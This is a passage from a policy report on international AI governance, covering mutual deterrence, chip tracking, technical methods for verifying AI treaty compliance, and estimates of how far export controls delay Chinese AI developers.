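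The danger might grow as defences improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left to them. Governments would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for risks that come from the race itself. They argue that if states would attack a rival's project anyway, it is better that they first agree on warnings and start with the mildest measures. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that states would attack, but someone who doubts it may worry that the policy would lead governments to regard a large data centre as a military target.

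Some RAND researchers propose reducing the fear that drives states to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Neither approach relies on threats of preventive war, but defences against an unknown superintelligence are hard to design in advance.

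### Chip security in a standoff

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track every high-end AI chip, much as they track material for nuclear weapons. The main aim is to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting dangerous AI, which Washington and Beijing both want. Chip security is therefore useful even if the two never sign an agreement.

Controls meant to keep China far behind fit the theory of mutual deterrence less well, because deterrence requires both sides to have projects they would hate to lose. If controls left China with little computing power, it would lose less from an exchange of sabotage and have more reason to attack while it still could. Controls could also push Chinese developers from rented foreign data centres to domestic ones, where American intelligence would probably find it harder to monitor them.

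MIRI proposes giving chips a larger role by moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because a rival can observe both long before a model becomes dangerous. That would make the threat easier to apply but delay some of AI's benefits. The result would closely resemble the halt treaty, enforced by sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not object to treaties as such. They think a voluntary halt would be worthless without a way to detect and stop violations, and they expect deterrence to hold for some years while states develop one. In the more stable versions of their plan, governments would verify chip locations and inspect data centres. Kratsios rejects this kind of outside scrutiny.

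## Can compliance be verified?

Governments that sign a treaty need to know whether the other signatories are keeping it, and governments that rely on threats of sabotage need to know when to carry them out. In both cases, somebody has to find the AI chips, work out what they are computing, and notice forbidden research that uses few chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on chips inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, expect hidden chips to be the harder problem.

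The methods on offer range from routine practice to designs on paper:

| Method | What it could reveal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and on-site inspections | Location and use of chips | Routine in nuclear and chemical treaties, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Tracing chips from the factory | Location | Companies have sales records, but there is no international register |
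| Timed signals to the chip | Location | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Satellite images | Location | Works for large sites |
| Power sensors | Use | Laboratory tests on single chips, simulations of whole data centres |
| Taps on network links | Use | Mostly designs |
| Security features inside chips | Use | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Use | Research methods |
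| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Location, use and forbidden research | Ready to start, with uncertain results |

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to follow, because inspectors could enter each one's identity number in an international register like Belfield's before it left the factory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The samples can be small. If an operator had secretly sold 5 per cent of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who asked to see 60 chosen at random would find at least one missing with a probability of

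1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This works only if the operator cannot copy the identity numbers onto other chips.

Between visits, timed messages can help to verify a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in southern Malaysia that quickly cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion may have delayed it, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet sends no reply.

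The US Congress may soon make location checks on chips compulsory. The Chip Security Act would allow checks through inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The chip industry's association called such requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. On 3 December the sponsors secured the last consent they needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is not yet law. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool to verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips,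 according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

That is a small share of the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch's search for large sites found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but might leave around a million unaccounted for.

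Export controls create records that a later inspectorate could start from. Licence applications name buyers and destinations, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 requires sellers to ask who uses the chips in many foreign data centres. These records would not cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, so inspectors would need China's production figures for those.

Smuggling also makes the records wrong. For example, a shell company might buy chips legally in Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear, while the records still list the chips in Malaysia. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Whoever holds smuggled chips has good reason not to declare them. A treaty might therefore have to offer an amnesty for them, which Washington would find hard to accept after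 years of prosecuting smugglers.

### How large a site can stay hidden

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

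Electricity records have a similar weakness, because paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load day and night. All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their evidence comes from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better by combining satellite images with informants and intercepted messages.

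What a hidden site could achieve depends on its size and the limit in the treaty. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so

days needed = FLOP in the training run ÷ (number of chips × 3.4 × 10¹⁹).

Suppose a company hides 750 H100s, just under the number that triggers the American remote-access rule. Together they perform 2.55 × 10²² FLOP a day. They would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. The same formula gives the times for larger sites:

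| Size of training run | 750 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Nearly 11 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 107 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Strict limits are therefore the hardest to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A secret site with 10,000 chips would take eight years to break that limit, but only three days to break the draft halt treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The treaty sets its limit this low, despite the difficulty, to leave a wide margin below the point where danger begins. A run just over it would be much less alarming than one just over 10²⁷. But inspectors would have to find sites far smaller than satellites can reliably detect, such as the 750 chips in the example, which would draw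 about three-quarters of a megawatt.

A cheater could also split a training run across several small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, would exempt data centres that are too small for a large training run, but acknowledges that this is risky because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each might all escape notice and still complete a forbidden run together, though probably more slowly than one building with 10,000.

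### Better algorithms and falling limits

The times in the table hold only while training methods stay the same. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

The owner of the 750 hidden chips then has no reason to start an eleven-year run. If the owner waits *t* years for better methods before starting, the total time in years is

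*t* + 10.7 ÷ 3ᵗ.

The total time is shortest when *t* is a little over two. By then the run needs about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and takes eleven months, so the owner has the model just over three years from now. The calculation assumes that training methods keep improving and that the owner can get the better ones. A working ban on research into such methods would slow a cheating owner down.

Without such a ban, governments would have to cut their limit by two-thirds every year to keep the same ability out of reach. Each cut would give inspectors more sites to visit and make the sites they did not know about harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

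The compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). If that continues, frontier projects will need more chips and power each year and will be harder to hide. A promise not to train anything larger than today's biggest models would therefore stay verifiable for longer than a promise to keep a particular ability from everyone, but it would give less protection as smaller models improved.

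### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, its operator would declare each large job: the model, the code, the data, and the chips and hours it used. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work took place and that the chips were not used for anything else important.

Inspectors can test an operator's declaration by repeating a little of the training. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick an interval at random, load the earlier copy onto chips they trust, run the declared code and data, and check whether the result approximately matches the later copy. An operator might still be able to fabricate a set of copies that passes, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests against forgery. Inspectors also can't use this method to detect jobs the operator left out of the declaration, even if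 the copies match perfectly.

Power readings may reveal whether a chip is training a model. During training, a chip regularly stops to update the model's weights. This step, which is absent when a chip is only running a finished model, changes the pattern of current the chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, five seconds at a time. Their software separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

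They also tried to fool the software. The best disguise mixed small updates to the model with a lot of ordinary use, and the software caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the training. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during an update raised that to at least 98 per cent. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent, depending on the method.

A different test does not require guessing how somebody might cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it did only permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings of training, disguised or not. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds.

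The method is most vulnerable when inspectors make the original recording, because the operator controls the chip at that point. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 short recordings of permitted work. When the set included 18 recordings of training, the alarm missed the best-hidden run and gave no false alarms that might have warned an inspector. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and later test the alarm with their own training runs. An alarm would not prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

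Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the pulse in power use that appears about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulated power data, their method detected nearly all undisguised training. An operator could blur the pulse by varying the amount of work in each step, but most such runs were still detected within a day, and in small experiments this disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated the test at a real data centre.

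Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder. The energy a chip uses for a given number of operations depends on the data and the precision of the arithmetic, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, they might reduce the amount they could not rule out to about 6 per cent of that capacity.

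If six per cent of peak output could also be hidden at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six months. Power monitoring of this quality could therefore support a high limit but not the one in the halt treaty, at least for large data centres that stay switched on.

Inspectors would also get evidence from devices on the network links, which would record random samples of the data passing between servers. Analysts would check whether this traffic fitted the declared job. The most thorough version would cover every link between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to allow it.

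Security features inside the chip could provide the most detail. The chip would start only with approved software, which would sign a record of every job. However, inspectors would be relying on records from the chip they were checking, and neither American nor Chinese inspectors would trust records from the other country's chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken this kind of protection. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion by the RAND paper's figures.

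Baker and colleagues propose using several verification methods at once. If three independent checks each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a cheater would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping all of them (0.3³ = 0.027). Real checks are less independent. For example, re-running work and comparing power readings both start from the operator's declaration, so neither can find a building that inspectors do not know exists.

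### Research that needs few chips

The draft halt treaty also bans some research into better training methods. A researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a cluster too small for these sensors to matter. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work.

That leaves people as the main source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes in which employees could privately read some of what their employer had declared. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so an employer could not easily keep them from talking to inspectors. They could report anonymously and might receive a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for conflicting answers. Governments could start both the programmes and the interviews quickly, because neither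 needs new technology.

Whether whistleblowers exposed a violation would depend on how many people knew about it and how loyal they were. A company of 5,000 would struggle to keep a large secret project from leaking, but a team of 20 might manage it. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own government if the project belonged to the state. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants AI companies to host might also notice forbidden work, but they would be of little use if a laboratory did not admit them.

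Automation could weaken these checks further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the human role is shrinking at every stage of AI development. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know about it and be able to report it. The work would then need more chips, which would help inspectors find it, but its power use would mostly look like that of a finished model in ordinary use. Inspectors would have to see what the systems were producing to tell whether an AI was designing its successor or writing accounting software.

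### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors often need the evidence that companies and governments most want to hide. To repeat part of a training run, they need the code, the data and a copy of the model. Even a power sensor could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and weights. A full list of data centres would also help a rival plan the sabotage described in the previous section.

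Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments examine the design of every sensor, take apart a random sample and keep the sensors off the internet. The repeated calculations would run in a small, separate data centre. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the result. The inspected side would control the building and everything that left it, and might let out only the word "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, proposes a similar combination of purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have verified.

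An agreement on safety tests would need the same kind of protection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists certifying test results as a separate goal from tracking chips and detecting training. Inspectors would want to know that a company had tested the model it actually uses, but the company would not want to hand that model over. The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot with Anthropic in which special hardware kept both the model and the test questions private. Both sides wanted the pilot to work, and the hardware has not had to withstand an attack by a hostile government.

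The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a more speculative option, in which a trusted AI system would read the sensitive records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. The United States and China would first have to agree on an AI that both trusted with their secrets. That would be hard because people do not know how to make AI reliably trustworthy, which is also the reason for the agreement.

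All of these methods may fail at military data centres. According to the Oxford report, detailed checks on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles. A government could also use the secrecy around weapons to keep inspectors out of the data centres where its armed forces train models.

### How soon inspectors could start

Two studies from July 2025 reached fairly optimistic conclusions. *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues thought they had found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that without much more research, cheaters could probably get around the chip features and sensors used for verification.

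Progress since then has been real but small in scale. IFP found in August 2026 that, by a generous count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, and that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype yet. A handful of researchers ran the power experiments of the following three months, and some of them shared the same rented test equipment.

IFP wants government, companies and charities to jointly build test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and then a complete data centre that outsiders can verify. In one proposed contest, each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Such contests would show whether the methods work against an opponent who studies the detector and adapts, which the power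 experiments have barely tested.

If a crisis forced the United States and China to sign an agreement this winter, they would have to rely on intelligence agencies, interviews, large teams of inspectors and shutting data centres down. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can confirm that it is running only permitted work. At known sites, a complete halt would therefore be easier to verify today than the limited slowdown that Amodei and many AI company employees want. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

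## How much time do export controls buy?

The tools for verifying a slowdown may take years to build. Amodei wants chip controls to preserve the American lead in the meantime. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind. These estimates do not show how much of the gap comes from the controls, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. The evidence is indirect: how few chips Chinese factories make, how many foreign chips Chinese developers get despite the controls, and what has happened since Washington restricted chip rentals in November.

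### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually take a Chinese model, find the American model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compares performance with a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

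1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. Epoch AI builds its capability index in a similar way from many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, instead averages test scores with weights it chooses itself. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the same Chinese model on both indexes. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills, in results quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The table also uses CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and a recent Epoch comparison reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

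| Chinese model | Published in 2026 | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | CAISI, tests in five fields | About 8 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July | CAISI, similar tests | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July | UK institute, hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July | scaling01, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
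| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | November | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, the model scored 44 per cent against 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while on one set of school mathematics problems it scored 97 against 100. Private tests are the better guide because developers cannot train on them. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis shows a steady one.

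Estimates of America's lead also depend on when they are made. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the best American models at designing web pages, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3 had never been close on the abilities that worry governments most. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to exploit 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

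Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. These percentages are a poor measure of time, because a few points on a test can represent a week's progress or a year's. They also depend on the test. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 60 for the leading Chinese models and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between.

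The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. A lead can shrink in months without shrinking in ability. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, usually Chinese, have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. It also found that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier has probably moved faster this year, so Chinese developers could be fewer months behind without having narrowed the gap in ability.

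### Chinese chip output

The controls most clearly affect the supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured by adding up its chips' total processing performance, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, provided Nvidia's grows faster. Anthropic also cites a study that estimates that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

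Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, far fewer than its customers want, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Tom's Hardware gives the speed of its upcoming Ascend 950DT as 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about half that of an H100. If all 750,000 chips were that fast, together they would equal

750,000 × (1,000 × 8) ÷ 15,832 ≈ 379,000 H100s.

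That is a small number compared with the 20 million frontier chips Epoch has counted worldwide, but enough for a very large training run. The chips would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven weeks if they worked together at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. But Huawei sells to many companies in many places, and they also need chips to serve users and run experiments. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds many of Huawei's chips but has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

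Chinese factories cannot easily make up the difference. SMIC, the foundry Huawei relies on, has limited capacity and cannot make the most advanced chips, partly because it struggles to buy the best machines. CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

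Market share figures look much better for China. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But the share could fall that far without any growth in Chinese production, if foreign sales dropped by about half and Chinese sales stayed the same. Chinese output is growing, but market share does not measure how much computing power the country has, and it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

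### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers have never had to rely on domestic chips alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk gave a higher estimate for rented chips, two-fifths. These figures are informed guesses because nobody keeps reliable records of either trade.

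The figures allow a rough estimate of what closing both routes would achieve. On the institute's numbers, Chinese developers would keep about 55 per cent of their computing power. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so they would lose

6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 5 months

of growth. With ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips, the loss would be about eight months. Both results assume that the United States closes the routes completely, that nothing replaces them, and that models improve in step with the computing power available. The delay would get longer each year if Chinese supply then grew more slowly than American supply.

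Megaspeed, which has data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how the two routes can overlap. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, said the company had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to go to China. An inspector who knew about its data centres might have taken it for an ordinary rental business. The revelation that Nvidia founder Jensen Huang had ties to a former Megaspeed executive led the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and the remote-access rule followed soon afterwards.

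Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. If all were H200s, they would have more than twice the computing power estimated above for Huawei's planned production. But Beijing let only a few companies buy H200s and capped the quantities, to promote domestic chips. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. More chips are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage got worse. In 2026 China's own limits have probably restricted its supply of this type of chip more than American ones have, so it is harder to attribute the whole shortage to US controls.

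### Distillation

Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with surprisingly little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its speculative estimate for Grok 4, released four months earlier by the American company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times as much. Yet the two models scored 145 and 147 on Epoch's index.

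Better training methods or distillation could explain that result. NDTV reported that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 user requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own. US security agencies made similar accusations against Chinese developers that month. China's government called the claims groundless, and Moonshot has attributed the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design.

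If Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, American companies could extend their lead by protecting their models better, even without new chip rules. If they rely on more efficient methods, neither better protection nor new chip rules would hold them back as much as supporters hope. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan thinks blocking distillation mostly slows the refinement of existing models, while limits on rented chips mostly slow the large training runs behind new flagship models.

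### First effects of the November rule

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but had not done so by late in the month. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Tencent's president has told analysts that the company will train and update its models more slowly.

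This is the best evidence so far that the controls can delay Chinese developers by months, but it has weaknesses. Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and companies may exaggerate the damage to win help from Beijing or excuse a late product. One source blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on better American protection against distillation, so the delay cannot be attributed entirely to the chip rule. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week as the reports of delay, and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size.

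Computing shortages had begun before the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, which will lessen the rule's effect on them. Smaller developers have no such reserves, and they need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

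Some Chinese companies will find other ways to get chips. Industry insiders told the Journal that companies are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. Clusters big enough to train a flagship model are hard to find this way, so the rule could slow the largest projects even if many smaller ones escape it.

### Slower now, more independent later

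Critics think the controls are pushing China to do without American chips. Paul Triolo argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that Chinese companies had built advanced models despite the controls. He put the cost to chip companies outside China at hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves them less to spend on research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long argued that the United States is safer if China depends on its technology. Chinese analysts told Global Times (2026) that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up China's move to domestic chips.

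Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to build its own chip industry. Anthropic points out that China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and its national chip fund began years before the controls. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also support this view, because the H200 was better than any chip China's own factories could make and Washington had already agreed to the sales. A critic could answer that by 2026 Beijing had learned from several years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Either way, selling China more chips now would probably not end its drive for independence.

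Export controls can slow China's AI developers for a few years while helping its chipmakers. A company that loses access to Nvidia's chips has to rewrite its software for Huawei's, which takes time, but its orders then fund the development of better Chinese chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Even the state-run Global Times quotes Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap at the top "could persist for quite some time".

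How long the slow period lasts depends heavily on controls on chipmaking machines, which limit how many chips China can make. Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, as a remaining bottleneck. A ban on selling chips increases demand for Chinese ones, so if the United States and its allies restricted chips but not the machines, they would give Chinese chipmakers both customers and the means to supply them.

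Developments in 2027 should show which effect is stronger. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips. If V5 comes close to the American models of its day, chip controls will have delayed China less than their supporters expect. Triolo told VOA that the test is whether Chinese systems can reliably sustain long training runs at close to Western levels of performance. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei for some time. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall well behind the other two, the cause is probably lost access to those Nvidia chips. If all four fall equally far behind the Americans, the cause could be better protection against distillation or faster American progress. Chinese factories' output of usable chips and memory units will be more informative than market shares.

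None of these tests would prove that the controls caused China's chip industry to grow, since Beijing was paying for that growth anyway.

### Spending a lead

Supporters of pacing want to use the lead to slow down, so its length sets a budget. METR measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If both countries are on that curve, a lead of 12 months is worth a factor of

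2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

When the best American model could do 20-hour tasks, the best Chinese model would be able to do tasks of about two hours. With a seven-month lead, the average since 2023, the American model could do tasks just under four times as long as the Chinese model could. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as useful or as dangerous.

Now suppose American companies observe Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days after each powerful new model. A year has room for four waits of 90 days or six of 60, and the lead shrinks with each one:

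| Waits completed | American advantage with 60-day waits | With 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 6.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 4.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 2.2 times | None |
| 5 | 1.5 times | – |
| 6 | None | – |

A lead of six months, closer to the present one, would pay for only two or three waits.

The table assumes that American progress stops during a wait, that Chinese developers continue at full speed, and that they neither steal nor distil the American models. Because of the first two assumptions, the table underestimates how long the lead would last. If researchers could progress at half speed with their older models, the same lead would allow twice as many waits. The third assumption has the opposite effect, because a stolen model could end the lead at once.

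Export controls enter the calculation through the speed of the rival. Let *w* be the months of American progress lost to waiting each year, and *r* the rival's speed as a fraction of the normal American speed. Each year the lead changes by

12 − *w* − 12*r* months.

With two waits of 90 days a year, *w* is about 6. If the rival does not slow down (*r* = 1), the lead shrinks by six months a year. If the controls cut the rival's speed by a quarter, the lead shrinks by three months a year. If they halve the rival's speed, the lead stays the same, and American companies could keep waiting this long each year for as long as the controls worked that well.

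Moonshot's forecast would put it in the last group if its releases came half as often and each brought the same improvement as before. But how long a lead lasts depends on the fastest rival. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei's chips and keeps its usual pace, how long the United States can wait will depend on DeepSeek, no matter how long Moonshot's next model takes.

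## Do chip controls make an agreement with China more likely?

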